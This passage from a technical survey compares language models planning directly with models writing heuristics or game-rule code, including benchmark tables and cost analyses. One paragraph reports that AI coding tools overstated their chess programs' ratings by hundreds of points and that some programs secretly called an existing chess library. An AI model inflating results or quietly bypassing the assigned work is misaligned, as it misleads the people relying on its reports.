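Placing B on C makes a goal fact true, but C is still on top of A, so the hand will have to take the tower apart. The crude heuristic gives the two moves the same score, while the better heuristic ranks the right move first.

*Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of the states it has found and always continues from the one that the heuristic estimates is closest to the goal. The plan it finds may not be the shortest, and a poor heuristic can slow the search, but the plan is always valid because the search applies only legal actions. A model that writes out a plan itself can include illegal actions.

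### Models that write the plan themselves

In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) asked nine models for complete plans for 93 problems from five domains. They compared the models with Fast Downward, a widely used planner, which had up to ten minutes per problem. The number of problems solved is calculated from the published percentages.

| Planner | Type | Solved, of 93 | Average time |
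|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | search program | 91 | not stated |
| o1 | reasoning | 59 | 141 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | reasoning | 59 | 113 s |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 54 | 99 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | general-purpose | 54 | 29 s |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 48 | 160 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general-purpose | 39 | 14 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 33 | 22 s |
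| Gemini 2.0 Flash | general-purpose | 22 | 15 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | general-purpose | 5 | 27 s |

The distilled R1 is a Llama model trained to imitate R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only five more problems with reasoning turned on, four of them in Blocksworld. Gemini's reasoning version solved 11 more than the ordinary one. The prompt asked every model for an overall strategy and a reason for each action, so the general-purpose models also wrote out some reasoning. No model solved more than one of the 19 problems in which robots tidy a house.

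These scores are out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests newer models on 360 new tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It also replaces all the names in the tasks with random strings, which doesn't affect a search program but removes clues that a language model could use. Each model had one attempt per task, while the search programs had 30 minutes on a single processor core.

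| Planner | Type | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | reasoning | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | search program | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | search program | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | general-purpose | 20 | 0 |

The new tasks are also much harder. In Goebel and Zips's tests, a Fast Downward configuration based on LAMA solved 98% of the problems, but LAMA solved only 57% of the new tasks. GPT-5 matched LAMA, and one of its correct plans was 1,729 steps long. A model must make fewer than one error per 2,000 steps to have even a 50% chance of writing a plan that long without a mistake.

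Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly outperformed Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, but the gap between them varied widely by domain. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Gemini also needed far more computing power.

With random names, Gemini still recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld. It solved seven fewer tasks in total across those four domains and seven fewer across the other four, so recognising a domain does not explain why the random names hurt its performance so little.

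The gap between GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models is very large, but the prompt asked for only the plan, so GPT-4.1 had little chance to work anything out in writing, while the others could reason before answering. Newer models leave less room for improvement on PlanBench, an easier test. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the tasks directly, though GPT-5 mini solved about 77%.

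### Writing a heuristic for each domain

A model can also write the heuristic and leave the search to a conventional program. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested this on the same eight competition domains.

For each domain, the researchers asked a model for 25 heuristics in Python, each in a separate request. The prompt contained the domain file, two example tasks, relevant code from the planner, and sample heuristics for two other domains. They ran greedy best-first search with each heuristic on a set of training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. They then used that heuristic to guide the search on 90 test tasks, many of them far larger. In Blocksworld, for example, the training tasks have at most 29 blocks, while the test tasks have up to 488.

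This is the best-of-n selection used in PUZZLEPLEX, except that the researchers chose programs on one set of tasks and scored them on another.

| Heuristic written by | Type | Solved, of 720 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 373 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 305 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | general-purpose | 296 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general-purpose | 283 | 39% |
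| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 214 | 30% |
| Best heuristic in Fast Downward | written by people | 324 | 45% |

R1's heuristics solved 90 more tasks than V3's, about a third more. R1's heuristics also beat the best general heuristic in Fast Downward, which V3's did not. This is the strongest evidence that a reasoning model writes better strategy code than its general-purpose counterpart. Both models had 25 attempts and the same selection process, so a few broken programs should not have affected the result much, although they did in PUZZLEPLEX.

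The 720 tasks are still weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because each model's score depends on just eight selected programs, one per domain. Most of R1's lead comes from two domains, Blocksworld and Spanner. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path and collects spanners, each of which can tighten one nut at the end. A worker who walks past too many spanners can no longer tighten every nut. One good idea, such as rejecting every state with too few spanners left, can therefore determine whether a program solves most of the domain's tasks.

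The two Gemini models differ by only nine tasks, which could easily be luck. The distilled R1 came last, so training a smaller model on R1's reasoning did not give it R1's ability to write heuristics.

Writing heuristics helps general-purpose models more than reasoning models. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* reports in its revised abstract that the heuristics solved substantially more tasks than direct planning, "particularly for non-reasoning LLMs". The newer tests of direct planning can be roughly compared with the heuristic results because they used the same domains and similar task sizes. R1 solved 44% of tasks directly and 52% with its heuristics. Among general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 solved 6% directly and V3 solved 39% with its heuristics. The reasoning model's lead therefore shrank greatly when the models had to write code, as it did on average in PUZZLEPLEX, but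 it did not disappear.

### When thinking time counts

In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026) found that GPT-4.1 did best overall. Their tasks involve quantities such as money or water, and some have infinitely many possible states. They used 18 domains from a 2023 competition and added two that are hard to express in PDDL, one of them a version of Pac-Man with predictable ghosts. Each of the 20 domains had 20 tasks, for a total of 400.

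The models received each domain as Rust code. One part of the code, the *successor generator*, lists the states that can follow a given state, and another checks whether a state meets the goal. The models wrote heuristics, also in Rust, to guide a greedy best-first search.

Each task had a budget of ten minutes, which covered both the search and the time the model took to write its answer. Tuisov and colleagues compared three ways of spending it:

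- *First to compile*: request heuristics until one compiles, then search with that one.
- *Until success*: if a heuristic fails, request another, up to ten in total.
- *Time slices*: divide the ten minutes into five or ten equal slices and use a new heuristic in each. The model has to write the heuristic and the search has to succeed within the same slice.

The first four columns of results show how many of the 400 tasks each model solved.

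| Model | Effort | First to compile | Until success | Five slices | Ten slices | Average writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | general-purpose | 234 | 272 | 276 | 281 | 36 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini | general-purpose | 165 | 241 | 235 | 246 | 19 s |
| GPT-5.1 | low | 188 | 242 | 239 | 256 | 45 s |
| GPT-5.1 | high | 218 | 257 | 32 | 0 | 235 s |
| GPT-5 mini | low | 223 | 251 | 244 | 241 | 45 s |
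| GPT-5 mini | high | 178 | 205 | 69 | 0 | 202 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not stated | 192 | 255 | 250 | 258 | 34 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not stated | 168 | 247 | 237 | 246 | 13 s |

The two zeros show only that the models ran out of time. A tenth of the budget is 60 seconds, but at high effort GPT-5.1 took almost four minutes on average to write a heuristic, and GPT-5 mini took more than three. Even two minutes was usually not enough.

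Tuisov and colleagues ran the model they label simply "GPT-5.1" at low reasoning effort, although OpenAI's default is no reasoning. It used an average of 1,282 reasoning tokens per heuristic, compared with 15,510 at high effort. They did not test GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, which would have been a better comparison than GPT-4.1. They class the Claude models as reasoning models but do not report whether they turned extended reasoning on.

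Individual heuristics from GPT-5.1 were more likely to work when it reasoned longer. At high effort, 55% led to a solution, compared with 43% at low effort and 36% for GPT-4.1. More than half of the gap between GPT-5.1 at high effort and GPT-4.1 comes from code that did not compile, a problem with 7% of GPT-5.1's heuristics and 30% of GPT-4.1's. Among heuristics that compiled, 59% of GPT-5.1's and 51% of GPT-4.1's led to a solution.

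Such a small difference in quality hardly justifies taking more than six times as long and spending nine times as much on each heuristic. If attempts were independent, two heuristics by GPT-4.1 would have a 58% chance of including one that works, slightly better than a single heuristic by GPT-5.1 at high effort. In practice, extra attempts help less. Ten independent attempts would solve about 99% of tasks, but GPT-4.1 solved only 70% with ten slices, so there must be some tasks on which nearly all of its heuristics fail.

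Under the until-success rule, GPT-5.1 at high effort had time for about two attempts in ten minutes, while GPT-4.1 had time for nearly ten. GPT-4.1 solved only 15 more tasks, and that lead depends on one domain, Farming, where it solved 19 of the 20 tasks and GPT-5.1 solved none. Without Farming, GPT-5.1 would lead by 257 tasks to 253.

A more elaborate heuristic can also slow down the search. In one domain, a buyer travels between markets to collect goods. About half of the heuristics that the Claude models wrote for it ran a full route-finding algorithm in every state, so the search ran out of time after a few thousand states even on medium-sized tasks. Heuristics based on a simple measure of distance solved 16 of the 20 tasks. GPT-4.1's elaborate Sudoku program in ProxyWar lost to simpler ones for a similar reason. Tuisov and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often failed by overcomplicating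 the problem, though they call this anecdotal.

### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is probably how each study counted thinking time. In the study with R1 and V3, the models wrote their heuristics before the test began, so R1's slowness did not count against it. Tuisov and colleagues counted the full writing time against every task, although the same heuristic can serve a whole domain. Spread over the 20 tasks in a domain, GPT-5.1's 235 seconds would be about 12 seconds per task. They acknowledge that when there is time to prepare heuristics in advance, it is best to generate as many as possible, and that requesting several at once could make high effort worthwhile.

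In the first study, R1 and V3 each wrote 25 heuristics per domain, and results on the training tasks determined which one was used. The second study had a time limit, so a faster model got more attempts. One success was enough, because a checker can verify a plan immediately. Quick, varied attempts were therefore worth more in the second study than in the first.

The models also differ. V3 and R1 share a base model, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 come from different generations. GPT-4.1 was also newer than V3 and probably stronger. The programming language may matter too, because Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes that appear in Python only when the program runs.

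A program that plays a strategy game is usually written once and then used for many games, which is closer to the first study. Four minutes of thinking adds little time per match if the program plays 10,000 matches. The delay matters more if the rules change often or each program plays only once.

### Repairing and proving heuristics

In 2026, researchers began to give models more useful feedback than a score. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics that guide a search to the goal without backtracking. This requires that there is always a next state with a lower estimate, and that following lower estimates never leads to a dead end. A checker looks for a state that breaks either condition and sends it to the model, along with the estimates for the possible next states.

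The crude heuristic from the blocks example fails at the first step because three goal facts are false at the start and three are still false whether the hand grabs B or C. The better heuristic falls from 6 to 5 if the hand grabs C and rises to 7 if it grabs B, so it correctly ranks grabbing C first.

With this feedback, Gemini needed an average of 3.4 heuristics per domain, compared with 25 for the earlier method. Sokoban required the most, about nine. The resulting heuristics also met the requirement on nearly all of the much larger test tasks.

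*LeanPlan* sets the harder goal of finding the shortest plan. It searches with A*, which guarantees the shortest plan only if the heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. For all 13 domains, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort wrote a heuristic and a proof that it never overestimates, and the proof-checking language Lean verified each proof.

On 900 competition tasks, the search solved 281 with these heuristics, while Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved 221. Much of the lead again came from Spanner, where *LeanPlan* solved 72 tasks and Scorpion 30, but *LeanPlan* also led in the other nine domains combined, by 209 to 191. Pereira and colleagues tested no other model or effort level, so it is unknown how much reasoning contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol worked for an average of 70 minutes per domain and cost about $17. It would have solved nothing under a ten-minute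 limit, but averaged over the 90 test tasks in a domain, its work took about 47 seconds and cost about 19 cents per task.

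## Moving the search from the model into a program

A model that writes a program to play a game does its reasoning once, instead of at every move, and the program can then examine thousands of positions per move with very little computation. In two Google DeepMind studies, programs written by Gemini models did at least as well in most games as strong reasoning models playing directly, although many of the wins came from the opponent's illegal moves. Neither study tested whether reasoning models write better programs than general-purpose models.

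### What each way of playing costs

Suppose a model plays G games of M moves each, writes T tokens per move and costs p per token. Writing a program costs W once, and running it costs c per move. Leaving out the price of reading prompts, the totals are

direct play = G × M × T × p

written program = W + G × M × c

The running cost c is usually a tiny fraction of a cent. When a model plays directly, more reasoning increases T, which makes every move more expensive. When the model writes a program instead, more reasoning increases only W.

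Kolasani and colleagues recorded how many tokens models generated when they played chess directly, and how much this cost. The table scales their token counts to a game in which the model makes 40 moves. The last column shows how many complete games $30 would buy at the recorded average cost.

| Model | Tokens per move | Tokens per 40 moves | Average cost per game | Games for $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
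| o3, medium effort | 5,040 | 201,600 | $7.36 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4,585 | 183,400 | $0.94 | 32 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 680 | 27,200 | $0.53 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 | 760 | $0.20 | 151 |

The recorded costs include prompts and depend on how long the games lasted. R1's average is low partly because many of its games ended early.

In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had the programming tools Claude Code and Codex write 34 chess programs in 17 languages. A first version in a mainstream language typically took a handful of prompts and an estimated $2 to $30. The strongest programs reached ratings of 1,900 to 2,100, while o3 at low effort reached only about 758 when it played directly. The two rating scales differ, the programming tools used newer models, and the strongest programs may have cost more than a first version. Still,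 the difference in scales can't easily explain a gap of more than 1,100 points.

Acher and Jézéquel also found that the tools overestimated their programs' ratings by 200 to 1,100 points, because the tools tested the programs in too few games and with too little time per move. A few programs cheated by calling an existing chess library. Both tools ran in high-reasoning mode throughout, so the study has no general-purpose model for comparison.

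### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can play well without much knowledge of strategy if it contains a good search method. Monte Carlo tree search needs only the rules of the game. It builds a tree of positions that starts from the current one, and it repeats four steps:

1. *Selection*: follow moves already in the tree, taking the one with the highest score at each position, until some legal move is still untried.
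2. *Expansion*: try that move and add the new position to the tree.
3. *Playout*: finish the game with random moves for both sides, or estimate the value of the new position with a formula.
4. *Update*: add the result to the record of every move on the path, counting one player's win as the other's loss.

When the program has run its allotted number of simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often. A common score for the selection step is

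score = average result + 1.41 × √(ln N / n)

where n is how often the search has tried the move and N is how often it has visited the position. Suppose it has visited a position 100 times and counts a win as 1.

| Move | Times tried | Average result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 1.36 |

The next simulation tries C, even though C has the worst results so far, because ten playouts are weak evidence. If C keeps losing, its score falls and the search goes back to the better moves.

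When a game has hidden information, each simulation first fills it in at random and then continues as usual. For example, if a player in a three-card poker game holds the king, the simulation gives the opponent either the queen or the jack. The program therefore also needs code that proposes hidden cards consistent with everything the player has seen. The search combines its records for the queen and the jack because the player cannot tell the two cases apart and has to choose one action for both.

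A language model can also take part in the search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a fairly small model entirely on board-game data. In one version, a search program called the model to evaluate positions. This version reached grandmaster level in chess while searching about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, compared with about 10,000 simulations for the earlier game-playing system AlphaZero.

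In the other version, the model wrote out the search tree in its answer. Schultz and colleagues had to leave out their largest trees, which had five moves at each of three levels and so at most 125 lines of play, because the text was too long. Evaluating positions with a general reasoning model would take far more computation than either version. If R1 wrote its usual 4,585 tokens for each of 1,000 positions per move, a 40-move game would take 183 million tokens.

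### Writing the rules as code

Language models can avoid long searches of their own by writing a game's rules as code and leaving the search to a standard program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). For each game, the model received a description and the records of five matches played with random moves. It then wrote functions that list the legal moves, produce the next position, determine what each player can see and award the points.

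The researchers turned each recorded move into a test. If the code predicted the wrong position or crashed, Gemini received the error message and tried again, up to 500 times. The system kept several versions of the code and usually revised one that had passed many tests or had seldom been revised.

For hidden-information games, Gemini also wrote code that generates a possible sequence of hidden events consistent with what a player has seen. It could also write value functions, which estimate how good a position is, like the heuristic functions used in planning. The value functions helped in only two games, generalised tic-tac-toe and a bargaining game. The search ran 1,000 simulations per move. Without a value function, it played ten random games from each new position, for a total of up to 10,000 random games per move.

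Five of the ten games have no hidden information: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, a larger version of tic-tac-toe and a chess-like game on a five-by-five board. The other five are Leduc poker, gin rummy, bargaining, Quadranto and Hand of war. The researchers created Quadranto, Hand of war, the larger tic-tac-toe and the chess-like game so that Gemini could not have seen code for them.

The programs played 100 games from each seat against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned before choosing its moves. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, a draw or a loss.

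| Game | Program won | Drawn | Program lost | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of war | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their method matches or beats Gemini in nine of the ten games, but forfeits decided several of these results. Players had to name a legal move without seeing a list of legal moves, and Gemini never finished a game of backgammon and forfeited 199 of 200 games of gin rummy. These wins show that code is good at following rules, as the chess tests of direct play would suggest, but they reveal little about strategy.

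Connect Four is much better evidence, because the program won 197 games without a forfeit. It also clearly won at generalised tic-tac-toe and Quadranto. In bargaining, it averaged 8.9 points to Gemini's 4.0. It was slightly ahead in Leduc poker, but the results varied too much to be sure of a difference.

### Where the written rules were wrong

Gin rummy was the hardest game to write as code. Even after 500 requests, the code passed only about three quarters of the tests on new games, and its guesses about hidden events passed only about half of theirs. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which has several stages and many special cases. The program lost on average to a player that chose random moves, so its success against Gemini came entirely from Gemini's forfeits.

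The Hand of war program also lost to the random player, by 119 games to 66. Its rules were about 98% accurate on new games, but 50 of its 118 losses to Gemini were forfeits. In another experiment, Gemini wrote the code without ever seeing the hidden cards, and the resulting program beat Gemini by 95 games to 67. The method therefore seems able to work for this game. The researchers suggest that this version could use a simpler description of the game.

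In the paper's detailed results, the backgammon program lost 185 of 200 games to a search that uses the true rules, though the text describes the programs as about as strong as that search in every full-information game. The written rules were correct in 99.93% of test cases, so either the few remaining errors mattered a great deal or something else weakened the program.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how a small error can matter this much. He added a rule to the chess-like game under which the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches its move limit. The rule decides about 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. He then left it out of the description he gave to GPT-5.4 mini and tested the resulting code on 40 random games. If a rule decides a share r of random games, the chance that N test games never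 reveal it is

(1 − r)^N

For this rule and 40 games, the chance is about 36%. It would be below 1% with 200 games and 88% with five, the number used in the study by Lehrach and colleagues.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed every test, but the missing rule had never come up in their test games. These nine won 34.5% of their games against a search that used the true rules, while an equal player would have won about half. When the missing rule did come up, the model failed to work it out from the examples. Describing the complete rules fixed most of the problem, and all 20 programs written from that description passed.

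### What is left for reasoning to improve

If two models both write a game's rules correctly, the same search makes their programs play equally well, even if one model reasons better and would be stronger when choosing moves itself. Better reasoning can help only by producing correct rules more often, better value functions or better guesses about hidden cards.

Simple games leave little room for improvement. Gemini needed an average of two requests for Connect Four and 17 for backgammon, but 144 for Hand of war. Aguilar Martín found that GPT-5.4 mini and the weaker GPT-5 nano both wrote Connect Four correctly on the first attempt. With search added, their programs beat the same models playing directly by 29 games to 1 and 30 to 0. Direct play cost at most half a cent per game, so the models probably did little reasoning. But in Rada and Lisý's tests, three leading models at high effort also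 lost all their Connect Four games to a tree search.

The two models did differ on the chess-like game, where four of GPT-5.4 mini's five programs passed the tests and none of GPT-5 nano's did. These models differ in size and generation, so the result shows that a more capable model can write better rules, but not that reasoning is the cause.

Training can also directly improve a model's ability to write game rules as code. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, trained a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, on example game programs and then rewarded it for code that passed tests. The examples mainly reduced syntax errors, and the rewards made the code follow the rules more closely. Hidden-information games remained difficult. A model may therefore improve at this task without learning to reason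 at length about everything else.

### AutoHarness

If the model chooses the moves itself and only needs help avoiding illegal ones, the code doesn't have to include all the rules. In AutoHarness, Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two functions for each of 145 text games, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. They removed lists of legal moves from the games, so the code had to determine the legal moves from the board.

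Gemini improved the functions over repeated rounds of testing. In each round, the code played ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, and each copy stopped at the first illegal move or crash. The system collected up to five failures and gave them to Gemini with the current code. Gemini had to repair both functions if the checker had approved an illegal move, but only the proposing function if the checker had correctly rejected it.

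The system kept many versions and balanced improving the best one against trying others, as in the study by Lehrach and colleagues. It averaged 14.5 rounds for the 32 games used in the later comparisons. Chess took 64 rounds and Reversi 62, while many simple games took one or two.

The finished code made only legal moves when tested on new playthroughs of all 145 games. The researchers then let Gemini 2.5 Flash choose moves and used the checker to reject illegal ones. A few illegal moves still got through in seven of the 16 one-player games, but far fewer than before. For example, the share of legal moves in the sliding-tile Fifteen Puzzle rose from 85% to 97%.

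With this help, Flash won 56% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. Pro had no checker, so this result compares two systems more than two models' strategies. Flash with the checker also beat Flash without it in 12 of 16 games. The improvement required no change to the model and no extra planning skill.

Lou and colleagues then asked Flash for complete programs that choose every move in the 16 one-player games. They changed the score that guides the revisions to

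0 after an illegal move, otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 × reward

where the reward runs from 0 to 1. A program therefore earns at least half the score for playing legally and the rest for playing well. The Minesweeper program shows what such code can contain. It marks squares that must hold a mine or must be safe, compares overlapping clues to find more of them, and guesses the square with the lowest estimated risk only when nothing is certain.

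As noted earlier, these programs narrowly outscored GPT-5.2 at high effort on average, but that lead depends on a few games. They also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly, by 0.870 to 0.707.

| Game | Written program | GPT-5.2, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |

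Without Peg Jump, GPT-5.2 would lead the programs 0.872 to 0.861. Only 78% of its Peg Jump moves were legal, so rule-following probably accounts for much of the gap. GPT-5.2 at high effort also played each game only five times, while the programs played each 20 times. The evidence therefore supports a rough tie between the programs and GPT-5.2, and a clearer lead for the programs over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

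The costs differ much more than the scores. Running GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning cost about $640 for 240 attempts, or about $2.70 each. Running the programs cost almost nothing, though the researchers do not report the cost of the many rounds of revision needed to write them. The researchers did not write complete programs for two-player games, because such programs usually need to search, which requires a full set of rules like those in the study by Lehrach and colleagues.

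Gemini 2.5 Flash is also a poor stand-in for a general-purpose model, because it can reason before answering. *ChessQA* (2025), a test of chess understanding, ran it with and without reasoning. Flash wrote all the programs, but Lou and colleagues specify a reasoning level only for GPT-5.2. Repeating the experiment with Flash's reasoning turned off would show how much of the programs' success came from reasoning and how much from testing.
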